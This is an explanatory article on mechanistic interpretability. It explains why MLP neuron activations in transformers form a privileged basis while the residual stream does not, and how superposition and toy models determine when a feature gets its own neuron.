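# Privileged bases and single-concept neurons in transformers

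## Neurons, the residual stream and features as directions

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. A transformer converts text into long lists of numbers, changes those lists layer by layer, and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out what the intermediate numbers stand for and how the model computes with them. A list of a thousand numbers is a point in a space with a thousand axes. A basis is a choice of such axes, and a *privileged basis* is one whose axes the architecture or the training process treats differently from other directions. It makes sense to ask what a single number in the list means if the axes are privileged, but otherwise the number depends on an arbitrary choice of axes and may not mean anything.

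Neurons are the numbers in a transformer most likely to have a meaning of their own. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied replications of OpenAI's GPT-2 and found a neuron that is active almost exactly when the previous word or word fragment contains a comma. Most neurons are much harder to describe. Understanding why requires knowing roughly how a transformer works and what it means for a model to represent something as a direction.

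### The path of one token

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the current token is "Barack" and the model has to predict the next one. An embedding matrix holds one vector for each token, and the vector for "Barack" becomes the starting value of the *residual stream* at that position. The residual stream is a vector, one per token position, that every layer reads from and writes to. A layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding the output of another matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues note in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that the vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

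A layer has an attention part and an MLP part. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head assigns a weight A_j to every position j up to the current one, with the weights summing to 1, and then adds

Σ_j A_j W_O W_V x_j

to the stream at the current position, where x_j is the stream at position j and W_V and W_O are learned matrices. If the text reads "President Barack", a head can in this way copy something about "President" into the stream at "Barack".

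The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position by itself. Its output is

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

and the order of operations matters for everything that follows. The matrix W_in turns the stream vector x into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. The bias b_in shifts each of these numbers by a fixed amount. The function σ then acts on every number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone; GPT-2 has a smoother relative, GELU, which multiplies each number by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below it. Finally W_out maps the long list back to the width of the stream, b_out adds a constant, and the model adds the result to the stream.

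A *neuron* is one coordinate of the MLP's hidden activations after the nonlinearity, σ(W_in x + b_in). Some authors use the word for any coordinate in the network. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses it only for values that have passed through an elementwise nonlinearity, and uses "units" or "dimensions" elsewhere. The narrower usage prevents much confusion here.

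Every neuron has two sets of weights. Its input weights are a row of W_in, and its activation is

n = σ(w_in · x + b)

The dot product w_in · x is large when the stream vector points in the same direction as w_in, so the input weights determine which inputs make the neuron active. The bias b acts as a threshold. If it is strongly negative, only a close match produces a large activation. The output weights w_out are a column of W_out and have the same width as the stream. The neuron adds n times w_out to the stream, and the MLP's whole output is the sum of these contributions over all neurons, plus the constant. A neuron could have input weights that match the embedding of "Barack" and output weights that raise the score of "Obama". Ferrando and colleagues compare this to a memory lookup, with the input weights as keys and the output weights as values, although a real neuron's key matches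 many inputs to some degree.

A normalization step rescales the stream before each attention or MLP part reads it. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. RMSNorm, a variant used in Llama 2 and other later models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Interpretability researchers usually absorb the learned scales and shifts into the neighbouring matrices, which leaves one scaling factor for each position that changes with the input.

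After the last layer and a final normalization, the *unembedding* matrix turns the stream vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax converts the logits into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k), where z_i is the logit of token i. Because every layer only adds to the stream, the final vector is the original embedding plus the outputs of all attention heads and MLPs. Each logit is therefore, apart from the normalization's scaling factor, a sum of contributions that can be inspected separately. The embedding's direct contribution, without the layers in between, can account for part of the tendency to continue "Barack" with "Obama".

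### Bases, rotations and directions

Two arrows of length 1 start where a horizontal and a vertical axis cross. One lies along the horizontal axis, with coordinates (1, 0), and the other along the vertical axis, with coordinates (0, 1). If both arrows turn 45 degrees anticlockwise while the axes stay fixed, their coordinates become roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The arrows keep their length and stay at right angles, but each now has a nonzero component along both axes. Turning the axes 45 degrees clockwise instead, with the arrows fixed, would give the same coordinates.

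In any number of dimensions, a *rotation* turns all vectors together and preserves their lengths and the angles between them, so it also preserves their dot products. The reverse rotation undoes it exactly. But a rotation changes the vectors' coordinates, so any statement about a single coordinate depends on both the vectors and the axes.

Word embeddings show why directions matter. In some embeddings, the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", lands at or near the vector for "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" thus behaves like an arrow for gender that one can add to other words. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use this example to introduce *features*. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents as a direction in activation space. If features with strengths f_1,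 f_2 and so on have the directions w_1, w_2 and so on, the activation vector is the sum

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + …

The king-and-queen arithmetic doesn't depend on any particular coordinate and would work just as well if all the vectors were rotated together. The gender direction may have a small component on every axis.

A neuron also corresponds to a direction, one of the axes in the space of MLP activations. A feature whose direction lies along such an axis is *basis-aligned*, so reading the neuron is the same as reading the feature. The elementwise function σ makes training more likely to produce this alignment but does not guarantee it.

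*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), does not restrict features to single directions. It allows any geometric structure in activation space, including curved surfaces, provided that its activation predicts a concept and that changing it changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Barez, Wu and colleagues also warn that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only way the model represents refusal. Single directions are the relevant case for the question about neurons, because a neuron's axis is a single direction.

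### Polysemanticity and superposition

A *monosemantic* neuron responds to one concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is strongly active whenever the token is "blue" and stays near zero otherwise. When a researcher raises or lowers its activation, the model's output shifts towards or away from blue-related text. A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a well-known neuron in an image model that reacted to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. A neuron that responds to both dogs and wolves would not count as polysemantic, because the two concepts are related. Human observers judge whether concepts are related, and they may be wrong.

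*Superposition* is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are not orthogonal (at right angles to each other). It concerns neurons only indirectly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern notion to early work on embeddings and notes its links with several older ideas in other fields. A plane has room for only two orthogonal directions, but it can hold three arrows at angles of 120 degrees, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Suppose each arrow has length 1 and only the first feature is active, with strength 1. The dot product with the first arrow is 1, as it should be, but the dot product with each of the others is −1/2, although those features are absent. This false signal is called *interference*. A ReLU removes it here by setting negative numbers to zero, so three features fit into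 two dimensions without error as long as only one is active at a time. If two features are active with strength 1, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 1/2. If all three are active with equal strength, the arrows sum to the zero vector, which is also the result when no feature is active, so the two states cannot be distinguished.

Superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at the same time, because they then rarely interfere with one another. High-dimensional spaces reduce the interference further, since the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Small networks trained on artificial data do learn to use superposition, and many researchers think it is the main reason neurons are polysemantic.

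The research note *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, which is one hypothesis that would explain it. If the axes of the sheet of paper are two neurons and the two arrows are features, each neuron responds to one feature before the rotation and to both after it, so both neurons become polysemantic. The features are still not in superposition, because there are only two of them in two dimensions, their directions are still orthogonal, and neither produces a false signal on the other. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the angles between feature directions, which a rotation doesn't change, together with the requirement that some procedure can read the features back to a stated accuracy. When features are only rotated, a suitable rotation can make each coordinate respond to a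 single feature again, but no rotation can do this when they are in superposition.

One may object that a trained network has no reason to end up with features turned away from its neurons, given that σ rewards alignment. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* offers several replies. Training may settle on a solution that is good but untidy, or a single neuron may stand for a blend of two properties that usually occur together. Its neatest case is a network of four neurons that learns to multiply two numbers x and y. A natural method rests on the identity

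xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

so the neurons respond to sums and differences of x and y. An observer who varies x and y one at a time finds neurons that react to both and may call them polysemantic, though the problem has just two dimensions and involves no superposition at all. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a further route, due to Lecomte and colleagues: a random starting point can assign two features to one neuron early in training, and later training reinforces the overlap even where there are neurons to spare. All the same, the research note concedes that it has no demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and it expects superposition to account for a substantial share of the cases.

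*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to show that if features outnumber neurons, some neuron must respond to more than one feature. The argument shows only that some neurons are polysemantic, not that all are. With three features and two neurons, for example, one neuron could respond to two features and the other only to the third.

### Ablation, kurtosis and entropy

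*Ablation* means replacing a component's activation with zero or with its mean, then running the model again to see what changes. If the predictions get worse, the component contributed something on those inputs, though the size of the change may depend on the replacement value.

*Kurtosis* measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and equals 3 for a Gaussian ("excess kurtosis" subtracts that 3). A neuron that stays near zero on almost all tokens and is strongly active on a few has high kurtosis, because the fourth power magnifies rare large values.

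*Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For next-token probabilities p_i, it equals −Σ_i p_i log p_i. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

### Two puzzles

If models store far more features than they have neurons, and place them in almost-orthogonal directions regardless of the axes, nearly every neuron should respond to a mixture of features. Most appear to. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activation. However, Gurnee and colleagues compared models that differed only in their random seed and found that between 1 and 5 per cent of neurons had a close counterpart, active on the same inputs, in the other models. In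 one of the larger models, this came to 1,253 neurons out of 98,304. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, such as a single letter or the position of a token in the text. Some features evidently get their own axis repeatedly, and superposition alone does not explain which ones or why.

Only linear maps read from and write to the residual stream, so its coordinates should have no particular meaning, and a large feature should spread over all of them. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, each would have a magnitude of about 1/36 of the feature's length. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model of this width and found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer took on extreme values. Such coordinates are called rogue dimensions. Since the linear maps favour no axis, the cause must lie elsewhere in the architecture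 or in how the model was trained.

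## Why MLP neurons form a privileged basis and the residual stream does not

To test whether a set of axes is privileged, we can rotate the activations, adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate, and check whether the model still computes the same function. If every rotation has an adjustment that preserves the function, the architecture gives no reason to prefer the original axes, but if most rotations have none, the computation depends on those axes.

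In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues classified tokens, logits, attention patterns and MLP activations as having a privileged basis, and the residual stream and the queries, keys and values inside attention heads as lacking one. They concluded that it makes little sense to look for "neurons" in the residual stream.

### Rotating the residual stream

The argument about the stream has one premise, that layers read from it and write to it only through matrices. Normalization complicates this premise, so we set it aside for now. Let R be a rotation matrix, whose transpose R^⊤ is the reverse rotation, so that R^⊤R is the identity. We can replace every matrix W that reads from the stream by W R^⊤, and every matrix W that writes to it by R W. The embedding counts as a writing matrix and the unembedding as a reading matrix. We also multiply biases added to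 the stream by R.

In the new model, the embedding produces Rx where the old one produced x. An MLP that reads this vector computes

W_in R^⊤ (R x) + b_in = W_in x + b_in

so every neuron has exactly the activation it had before. The MLP then writes R·MLP(x), and the stream becomes

R x + R·MLP(x) = R (x + MLP(x))

which is again the old stream, rotated. The same holds for attention. The queries, keys and values come out unchanged, so the attention weights do too, and each head's output arrives in the stream with a factor R. After the last layer the unembedding computes W_U R^⊤ R x = W_U x, and the logits are the same as in the old model.

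Suppose the stream has two coordinates and currently holds (1, 0), and a neuron has input weights (2, 0). Their dot product is 2. After a 45-degree rotation, the stream holds (0.71, 0.71) and the input weights are (1.41, 1.41), so the dot product is still 2. The neuron appears to read only the first coordinate before the rotation and both coordinates equally after it. Yet the original and rotated models give the same output on every text, so the difference is only a matter of convention.

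*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved this invariance for whole transformers and used it to make models smaller. The method rotates the stream until its directions of greatest variance lie along the coordinate axes, then deletes the coordinates with the least variance. It removed up to 25 per cent of Llama 2 70B's parameters while keeping 99 per cent of the original performance on tasks without examples in the prompt. The rotation alone does not change the model's outputs, so any loss in performance comes from the deletion.

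Computers round numbers, and rounding does depend on the coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues tested whether this matters. They took a trained model with 200 million parameters and a rotation-invariant form of normalization, folded random rotations into its matrices and measured the loss again. On average, the loss rose slightly from its baseline of about 3.02 nats, but much less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

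The stream can also be widened without affecting the model's function. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that R may be a tall rectangular matrix with orthonormal columns, which places the stream inside a wider one. For example, a model with 768 stream coordinates has equivalents with 1,000. Not all neural networks with a residual stream have this symmetry. ResNets, a family of image models, lack it because they apply a nonlinear function either to the stream itself or to what each layer reads from it.

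### Rotating the neurons

The same rotation does not work inside the MLP. Let h = W_in x + b_in be the input to the nonlinearity σ. Multiplying W_in and b_in by R turns h into Rh. Because σ acts before W_out, reversing the rotation in W_out restores the original output only if σ(Rh) = Rσ(h).

The result of applying ReLU to a vector depends on which axes ReLU acts along. Without any rotation, ReLU maps h = (1, −1) to (1, 0). Rotating h anticlockwise by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating h clockwise by 45 degrees instead gives (0, −1.41), which ReLU maps to (0, 0), and rotating back still gives (0, 0).

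Replacing the reverse rotation with another matrix cannot repair the damage. For the anticlockwise case, the calculation above shows that the matrix would have to send (1.41, 0) to (1, 0). It would also have to work for h = (0, −1), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). The rotation moves this h to (0.71, −0.71), and ReLU then gives (0.71, 0), so the matrix would have to send (0.71, 0) to (0, 0). But any matrix that does this must also send (1.41, 0), which is twice (0.71, 0), to (0, 0) rather than (1, 0).

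Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of basis do survive. They looked for the invertible matrices A for which some matrix B satisfies

σ(A h) = B σ(h) for every h.

Every invertible A qualifies if σ is the identity, but only permutations qualify if σ is the sigmoid. For ReLU, the matrices that qualify are permutations combined with a positive rescaling of each coordinate.

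First let h be −1 in one coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Then ReLU(h) is zero, so ReLU(Ah) must be zero too, and the corresponding column of A has no negative entries. This holds for every coordinate, so A has no negative entries. When h has none, ReLU changes nothing on either side, so B must equal A. Now suppose that a row of A had two positive entries, p and q. With all other coordinates at zero, the new neuron would compute ReLU(p h_1 + q h_2), but by the equation it must equal p ReLU(h_1) + q ReLU(h_2). For h_1 = 1 and h_2 = −1, the first expression is less than p and the second is exactly p. So each row has at most one positive entry, and because A is invertible, each row and each column has exactly one. A new neuron cannot mix two old ones, because a negative value of one would cancel part of a positive value of the other before ReLU is applied.

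Permuting the neurons only renumbers them, reordering the rows of W_in, the entries of b_in and the columns of W_out in the same way. Rescaling multiplies a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number α and divides its output weights by α. A ReLU neuron with an activation of 10 therefore doesn't necessarily have a larger effect than one with an activation of 1, because the effect also depends on the output weights. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues had to fix this scale by hand before plotting their networks' weights.

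For GELU, the nonlinearity in GPT-2, *Relative Representations* (2024) likewise reports that neurons can be at most reordered and rescaled without changing what the layer computes. GELU's formula rules out rescaling too. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 more than doubles the output, from 0.84 to 1.95, but doubling it from −1 to −2 moves the output closer to zero, from −0.16 to −0.05. No fixed factor in the output weights can compensate for both, so only the order of GPT-2's neurons is arbitrary.

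Godfrey and colleagues also proved a kind of converse. The matrices allowed for ReLU are exactly those that map the positive halves of the neuron axes onto one another, and any finite set of half-lines from the origin that all these matrices preserve must lie along the neuron axes. The axes can therefore be recovered from the set of allowed matrices alone. This is impossible for the residual stream, because its allowed matrices include every rotation and no finite set of half-lines is preserved by all of them.

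One experiment tested the difference on small image classifiers without residual connections. After training a network, the researchers changed the values entering one nonlinearity, either by an allowed permutation and rescaling or by a random rotation. They then froze the network up to that point and trained the remaining layers for another 50 epochs. The networks lost much less accuracy after the allowed changes than after the rotations, as the theory predicts. The experiment did not test whether individual neurons in such a network mean anything.

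### Gated MLPs

Many newer language models use a *gated* MLP, which has two input matrices. In the common SwiGLU variant the hidden activations are

SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth function similar to GELU. A third matrix, W_down, writes the result to the stream. A neuron in such a model is one coordinate of the product. The argument about the residual stream carries over without difficulty, because both input matrices can absorb R^⊤ and W_down can absorb R, as *QuaRot* (2024) spells out.

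The neuron axes would be privileged here even without SiLU, because the coordinate-by-coordinate product depends on them. Suppose the two branches, without SiLU, produced (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their product would be (0, 0). Rotating both outputs by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), whose product is (−0.5, 0.5). Any matrix that maps this back to (0, 0) loses information, because an invertible matrix sends only the zero vector to zero.

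SwiGLU neurons can be rescaled in a way that ordinary neurons cannot. SiLU fixes the scale of the gate branch, as GELU does for an ordinary neuron, but the other branch is linear. One can therefore multiply a row of W_up by any nonzero number c and divide the matching column of W_down by c without changing the model's output. Since c can be negative, the sign of a SwiGLU neuron's activation is arbitrary. For example, if a neuron has strongly negative activations on French text, setting c = -1 makes them equally strong and positive. The neuron still adds the same vector to the residual stream, because that vector is the activation times the output weights, and both have changed sign.

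### Normalization

The derivation for the residual stream left out the normalization before each layer. LayerNorm seems to contradict the derivation, because its mean subtraction and learned scales both depend on the choice of coordinates.

Subtracting the mean does not commute with rotation. The vector (3, 1) has mean 2 and becomes (1, −1), with length 1.41. Rotated by 45 degrees it is (1.41, 2.83), with mean 2.12, and subtracting that leaves (−0.71, 0.71), with length 1. In geometric terms, the subtraction removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). This direction is therefore special, but it makes the same angle with every coordinate axis and so cannot favour one coordinate over another. The subtraction is also linear. Ashkboos and colleagues write it as multiplication by the matrix

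M = I − (1/d) 1 1^⊤

where d is the number of coordinates and 1 is the vector of ones. They multiply M into the embedding and every writing matrix, which keeps the mean of the stream at zero from the start and makes the later subtractions redundant.

LayerNorm's learned scales form a diagonal matrix G, which commutes with all rotations only if its entries are equal. RMSNorm, as defined in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), also has a separate scale for each coordinate. But a weight matrix always follows the scaling, and one can merge G into it. If u is the normalized vector before scaling, the MLP computes W_in G u, so one can store W_in G as the new input matrix and drop G. The same works for the query, key and value matrices, and for the unembedding after the final normalization. One can also move LayerNorm's learned shift into the biases.

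The remaining step is division by the root mean square, which depends only on the vector's length. A rotation preserves length, so rotating and dividing can happen in either order. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves this, and the proof holds even with the small constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero. In a purely linear stream, any invertible matrix M could replace R, with M^(−1) on the reading side, as Elhage and colleagues note for word embeddings. But such a matrix may stretch some directions more than others, which would change the root mean square, so normalization leaves only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

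Whether the residual stream has a privileged basis also depends on where the normalization is. *QuaRot* assumes that it comes before each block and acts only on the copy that the block reads, as in most current language models. The original transformer instead normalizes the stream itself after each addition. The normalization gains then also scale what the residual connection carries to later layers, and no matrix on that path can absorb them. The architecture therefore privileges the stream's coordinates, unless all the gains in each normalization are equal.

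LayerNorm's gains can be folded into the weights that follow, so LayerNorm does not make the model's function depend on the stream's coordinates. The coordinates may still affect training, because each one has its own gain parameter while the model learns.

### Inside an attention head

A head computes a query q = W_Q x at the current position and a key k = W_K x at each position it can attend to. The attention score is the dot product q · k. If S is a rotation, replacing W_Q with S W_Q and W_K with S W_K leaves every dot product unchanged. Similarly, replacing W_V with S W_V and W_O with W_O S^⊤ leaves the head's output W_O W_V x unchanged. There is therefore no more reason to expect the third coordinate of a query or a value to be meaningful than the third coordinate of the residual stream. The attention weights are different because each belongs to a particular position in the text, so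 mixing two of them would mix two tokens.

*Rotary position encoding*, which many models use to keep track of word order, restricts this freedom. It groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. If P_t is the combined rotation at position t, the score between a query at position t and a key at position s is

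(P_t q) · (P_s k) = q^⊤ P_(s−t) k

and so depends on the distance between the two positions. With the extra rotation S it becomes q^⊤ S^⊤ P_(s−t) S k. The two agree for all queries and keys only if S commutes with the position rotations, and *Privacy from Symmetry* shows that an arbitrary S does not.

Suppose the first two coordinates turn by 1 radian per token and the next two by 0.01 radians. An S that mixes the first coordinate with the third would change the scores, because it combines a fast component with a slow one. An S that only turns the first pair within its own plane does not change the scores, because rotations in a plane commute. The encoding distinguishes a plane for each speed, but no axes within those planes. The residual stream keeps its full symmetry, because W_Q and W_K absorb R^⊤ before the position rotations apply, and the values do not pass through the encoding.

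### Meaningful directions in the residual stream

The unembedding gives the residual stream meaningful directions, such as one for "Obama", without giving a meaning to any individual coordinate. If u is the row of W_U for "Obama", the token's logit is u · x, so moving the stream x along u raises that logit. Rotating the stream and the unembedding together changes x to Rx and u to Ru, which leaves the logit the same but changes the entries of u. GPT-2's smallest version also has 50,257 tokens and only 768 stream coordinates, so most token directions could not have an axis of their own.

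By the same reasoning, a claim about the residual stream is doubtful if rotating the stream would make it false. Rotations preserve dot products, so the angle between two directions that the model uses is a fact about the model. Examples are the angle between a neuron's output weights and a row of the unembedding, or between one neuron's output weights and a later neuron's input weights. For neurons in the last layer, Elhage and colleagues multiply the unembedding by the MLP's output matrix to get a table of each neuron's direct effect on every logit, up to the scaling of the final normalization. Rotating the stream does not change this table. Claims about whole subspaces also stay true under rotation. For example, Elhage and colleagues found that the embeddings and unembeddings of their larger models lie mostly within a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest largely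 free for communication between layers.

Directions in the stream also differ in how much the output depends on them. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) rotates the stream and deletes directions, as *SliceGPT* does, but chooses them by their effect on the model's output as well as by their variance. At 10 per cent compression of Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the divergence from the original model's output distribution from 0.75 to 0.40. If one rotated the original model first, the method would find the same directions with different coordinates. The stream can therefore have a great deal of structure without a privileged basis, but an analyst cannot find that structure by reading off coordinates.

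### Privileged and basis-aligned

The symmetry argument shows that σ acts differently on the neuron axes than on other directions, but it does not show that features will lie along those axes. The sources have not always distinguished these two claims. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al.) defines a privileged basis as one where the architecture encourages features to align with the axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* separates the claims more carefully, saying that an activation function makes the axes special and *potentially* encourages alignment.

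We can expect some encouragement for features to align with neurons because each neuron can apply its threshold to only one quantity. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to keep the positive values of two features and discard the negative ones. If each feature has its own neuron, ReLU does this directly. If the features lie at 45 degrees to the axes, as in the earlier example, feature values of (1, −1) should become (1, 0), but ReLU leaves them unchanged. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares this to a processor whose instructions operate on whole bytes. Programs could scatter a number's bits across memory, but it is more efficient to keep them together in the units the instructions operate on.

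The strength of this pressure depends on what the layer computes. ReLU leaves both the vector (3, 1) and its rotated version (1.41, 2.83) unchanged, so the rotation makes no difference to how ReLU acts on this input. If all of a layer's inputs were like this, the neurons would act linearly and their axes would be as arbitrary in practice as those of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observed this in small networks with a ReLU hidden layer, which they trained only to reproduce their input, a task the nonlinearity doesn't help with. When the hidden layer had biases, training made all of them positive, which shifted the neurons into the range where ReLU leaves its input unchanged. The architecture still had a privileged basis, but the trained networks made little use of it.

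Even when a layer needs its nonlinearity, it may need it for combinations of features rather than individual features, like the sums and differences in the multiplication network described earlier. Superposition also makes features less likely to align with individual neurons.

The residual stream's coordinates may still look different from one another after training. Every trained model has rotated equivalents that are just as good, but an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight can make training more likely to reach some of them than others.

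Elhage and colleagues had expected the activation function to make MLP neurons comparatively easy to interpret, but they had trouble finding plausible hypotheses for most neurons. The exceptions were neurons about 5 per cent of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

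## When a feature gets a neuron to itself

The symmetry argument shows that the neuron axes are special, but not which features will lie along them. This is hard to study in real models because nobody has a list of their features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues therefore trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had defined. Whether a feature got its own neuron depended mainly on how much it mattered to the loss and how often it was active.

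### Storing features in too few dimensions

Each input in the simplest toy model is a list of n numbers, and each number counts as one feature. A feature x_i is zero with probability S, the *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. We write p = 1 − S for the probability that it is active. A matrix W compresses the n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and the transpose of W expands them again:

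h = W x

x′ = ReLU(W^⊤ h + b)

Training minimizes the average of

L = Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where the *importance* I_i sets how heavily errors on feature i count. The i-th column of W is the direction that represents feature i.

Elhage and colleagues trained such networks with five hidden dimensions and 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all features were always active, the network gave the five most important ones orthogonal directions and ignored the other 15. With sparser features it stored more than five, at first by placing pairs of features in opposite directions. This sharing began among the less important features and reached the most important ones only at high sparsity. Networks without the output ReLU never shared dimensions, however sparse the features were.

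The smallest case has two independent, equally important features and a single number h to store them in. One option is to store x_1 and guess a constant for x_2. The best constant leaves an expected loss equal to the variance of x_2, which is p/3 − p²/4. The other option is to store both features in h = x_1 − x_2 and use the outputs ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). Both outputs are exact if at most one feature is active. If both are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The expected loss over all inputs is p²/3.

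The factor p² is the probability that both features are active on the same input. This happens on 25 per cent of inputs at p = 0.5 and on 0.01 per cent at p = 0.01. At p = 0.5, the loss from sharing the dimension is 0.083, slightly lower than the 0.104 from ignoring one feature. At p = 0.01, the loss from sharing is about a hundred times smaller than the loss from ignoring one. Above p = 4/7, giving the dimension to one feature produces the lower loss.

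Unequal importance moves this boundary. If x_2 is a tenth as important as x_1, sharing is better only below p = 0.16, because a collision also damages the more important feature. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance, and found abrupt switches between ignoring a feature, making it share a dimension and giving it its own, much as the calculation predicts.

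However, low sparsity does not guarantee a dedicated dimension, even in this model. Shi and colleagues cite a calculation by Tom McGrath for a version without the bias b. When both features are important and often active, the weights can end up close to 0.71 for both, so that h is proportional to the sum of the features.

The p² formula also assumes that features are active independently of each other. Two features that are each active on half of all inputs, but never on the same one, never collide. In networks with two hidden dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that mutually exclusive features tended to have opposite directions. Features that usually occurred together had orthogonal directions if there was room, and otherwise lay close together or merged into one.

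### Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer

In this model, a feature with its own dimension does not have its own neuron. The hidden vector h passes through no nonlinearity, so rotating W does not change any output. Elhage and colleagues next applied a ReLU to the hidden layer as well, h = ReLU(Wx). This gives the layer a privileged basis, which makes it meaningful to ask what each neuron represents.

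At each sparsity level, the researchers trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five neurons, then examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were frequently active, the neurons were monosemantic. As features became sparser, more neurons responded to several features, and at intermediate levels the network contained both kinds of neuron. Each feature in superposition typically corresponded to a small set of neurons.

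Sets of neurons help because a single ReLU neuron cannot hold two features in opposite directions, as h = x_1 − x_2 did above: ReLU would erase x_2 whenever it occurred alone. Consider instead four neurons and six features, one feature for each pair of neurons. The feature for neurons 1 and 2 adds its value to both of them, the feature for neurons 1 and 3 adds its value to those two, and so on. Every neuron then responds to three features. To read the feature for neurons 1 and 2, one can compute

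ReLU((h_1 + h_2 − h_3 − h_4) / 2)

If only this feature is active, with value x, the result is x. If only the feature for neurons 1 and 3 is active, h_1 and h_3 cancel and the result is 0. The code is exact as long as one feature is active at a time. But if the feature for neurons 1 and 2 and the feature for neurons 3 and 4 are both active with value 1, all four neurons equal 1 and every reading is 0. Four dedicated neurons would avoid this error, but they would leave two features unrepresented.

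However, as the previous section described, a network that only reproduces its input doesn't use the ReLU in its hidden layer if it can do the task without it. A better test would use a task that requires a nonlinearity.

### Computing absolute values with shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues chose the absolute value. The features now range from −1 to 1, and the network must output |x_i| for each. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two neurons per feature are enough. A network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution.

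They then trained networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, enough for only 20 features at two neurons each. When features were often active, every neuron represented a single feature. When features were rarely active, the neurons mixed them, and the network still approximated their absolute values. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic while others became highly polysemantic.

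Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main feature, so it would seem monosemantic to someone who looked only at those. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had seen the same pattern in real language models.

In one network, two features shared a neuron in the following way. Suppose the neuron has input weights 2 for x_1 and −1/2 for x_2, and output weights 1/2 for the first output and 2 for the second. When x_1 is 1 and x_2 is 0, the neuron's activation is 2. It adds 1 to the first output, which is correct, and 4 to the second, which should be 0. When x_1 is 0 and x_2 is −1, the activation is 1/2, so the neuron correctly adds 1 to the second output and adds only 1/4 to the first. Another neuron, active when x_1 is positive, removes the larger error by subtracting a large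 amount from the second output, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero. This mechanism explains most of what the shared neurons did in that network, though a few weights remained unexplained.

### Capacity as a limited resource

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated dimensions as a limited resource that training divides among features. They defined the capacity of feature i as

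C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where w_i is the feature's direction and the sum includes j = i. A feature orthogonal to all others has capacity 1. The three arrows at 120 degrees from the first section have dot products of −1/2 with one another, so each has capacity 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and together they use the two dimensions of the plane. In general the capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions, D.

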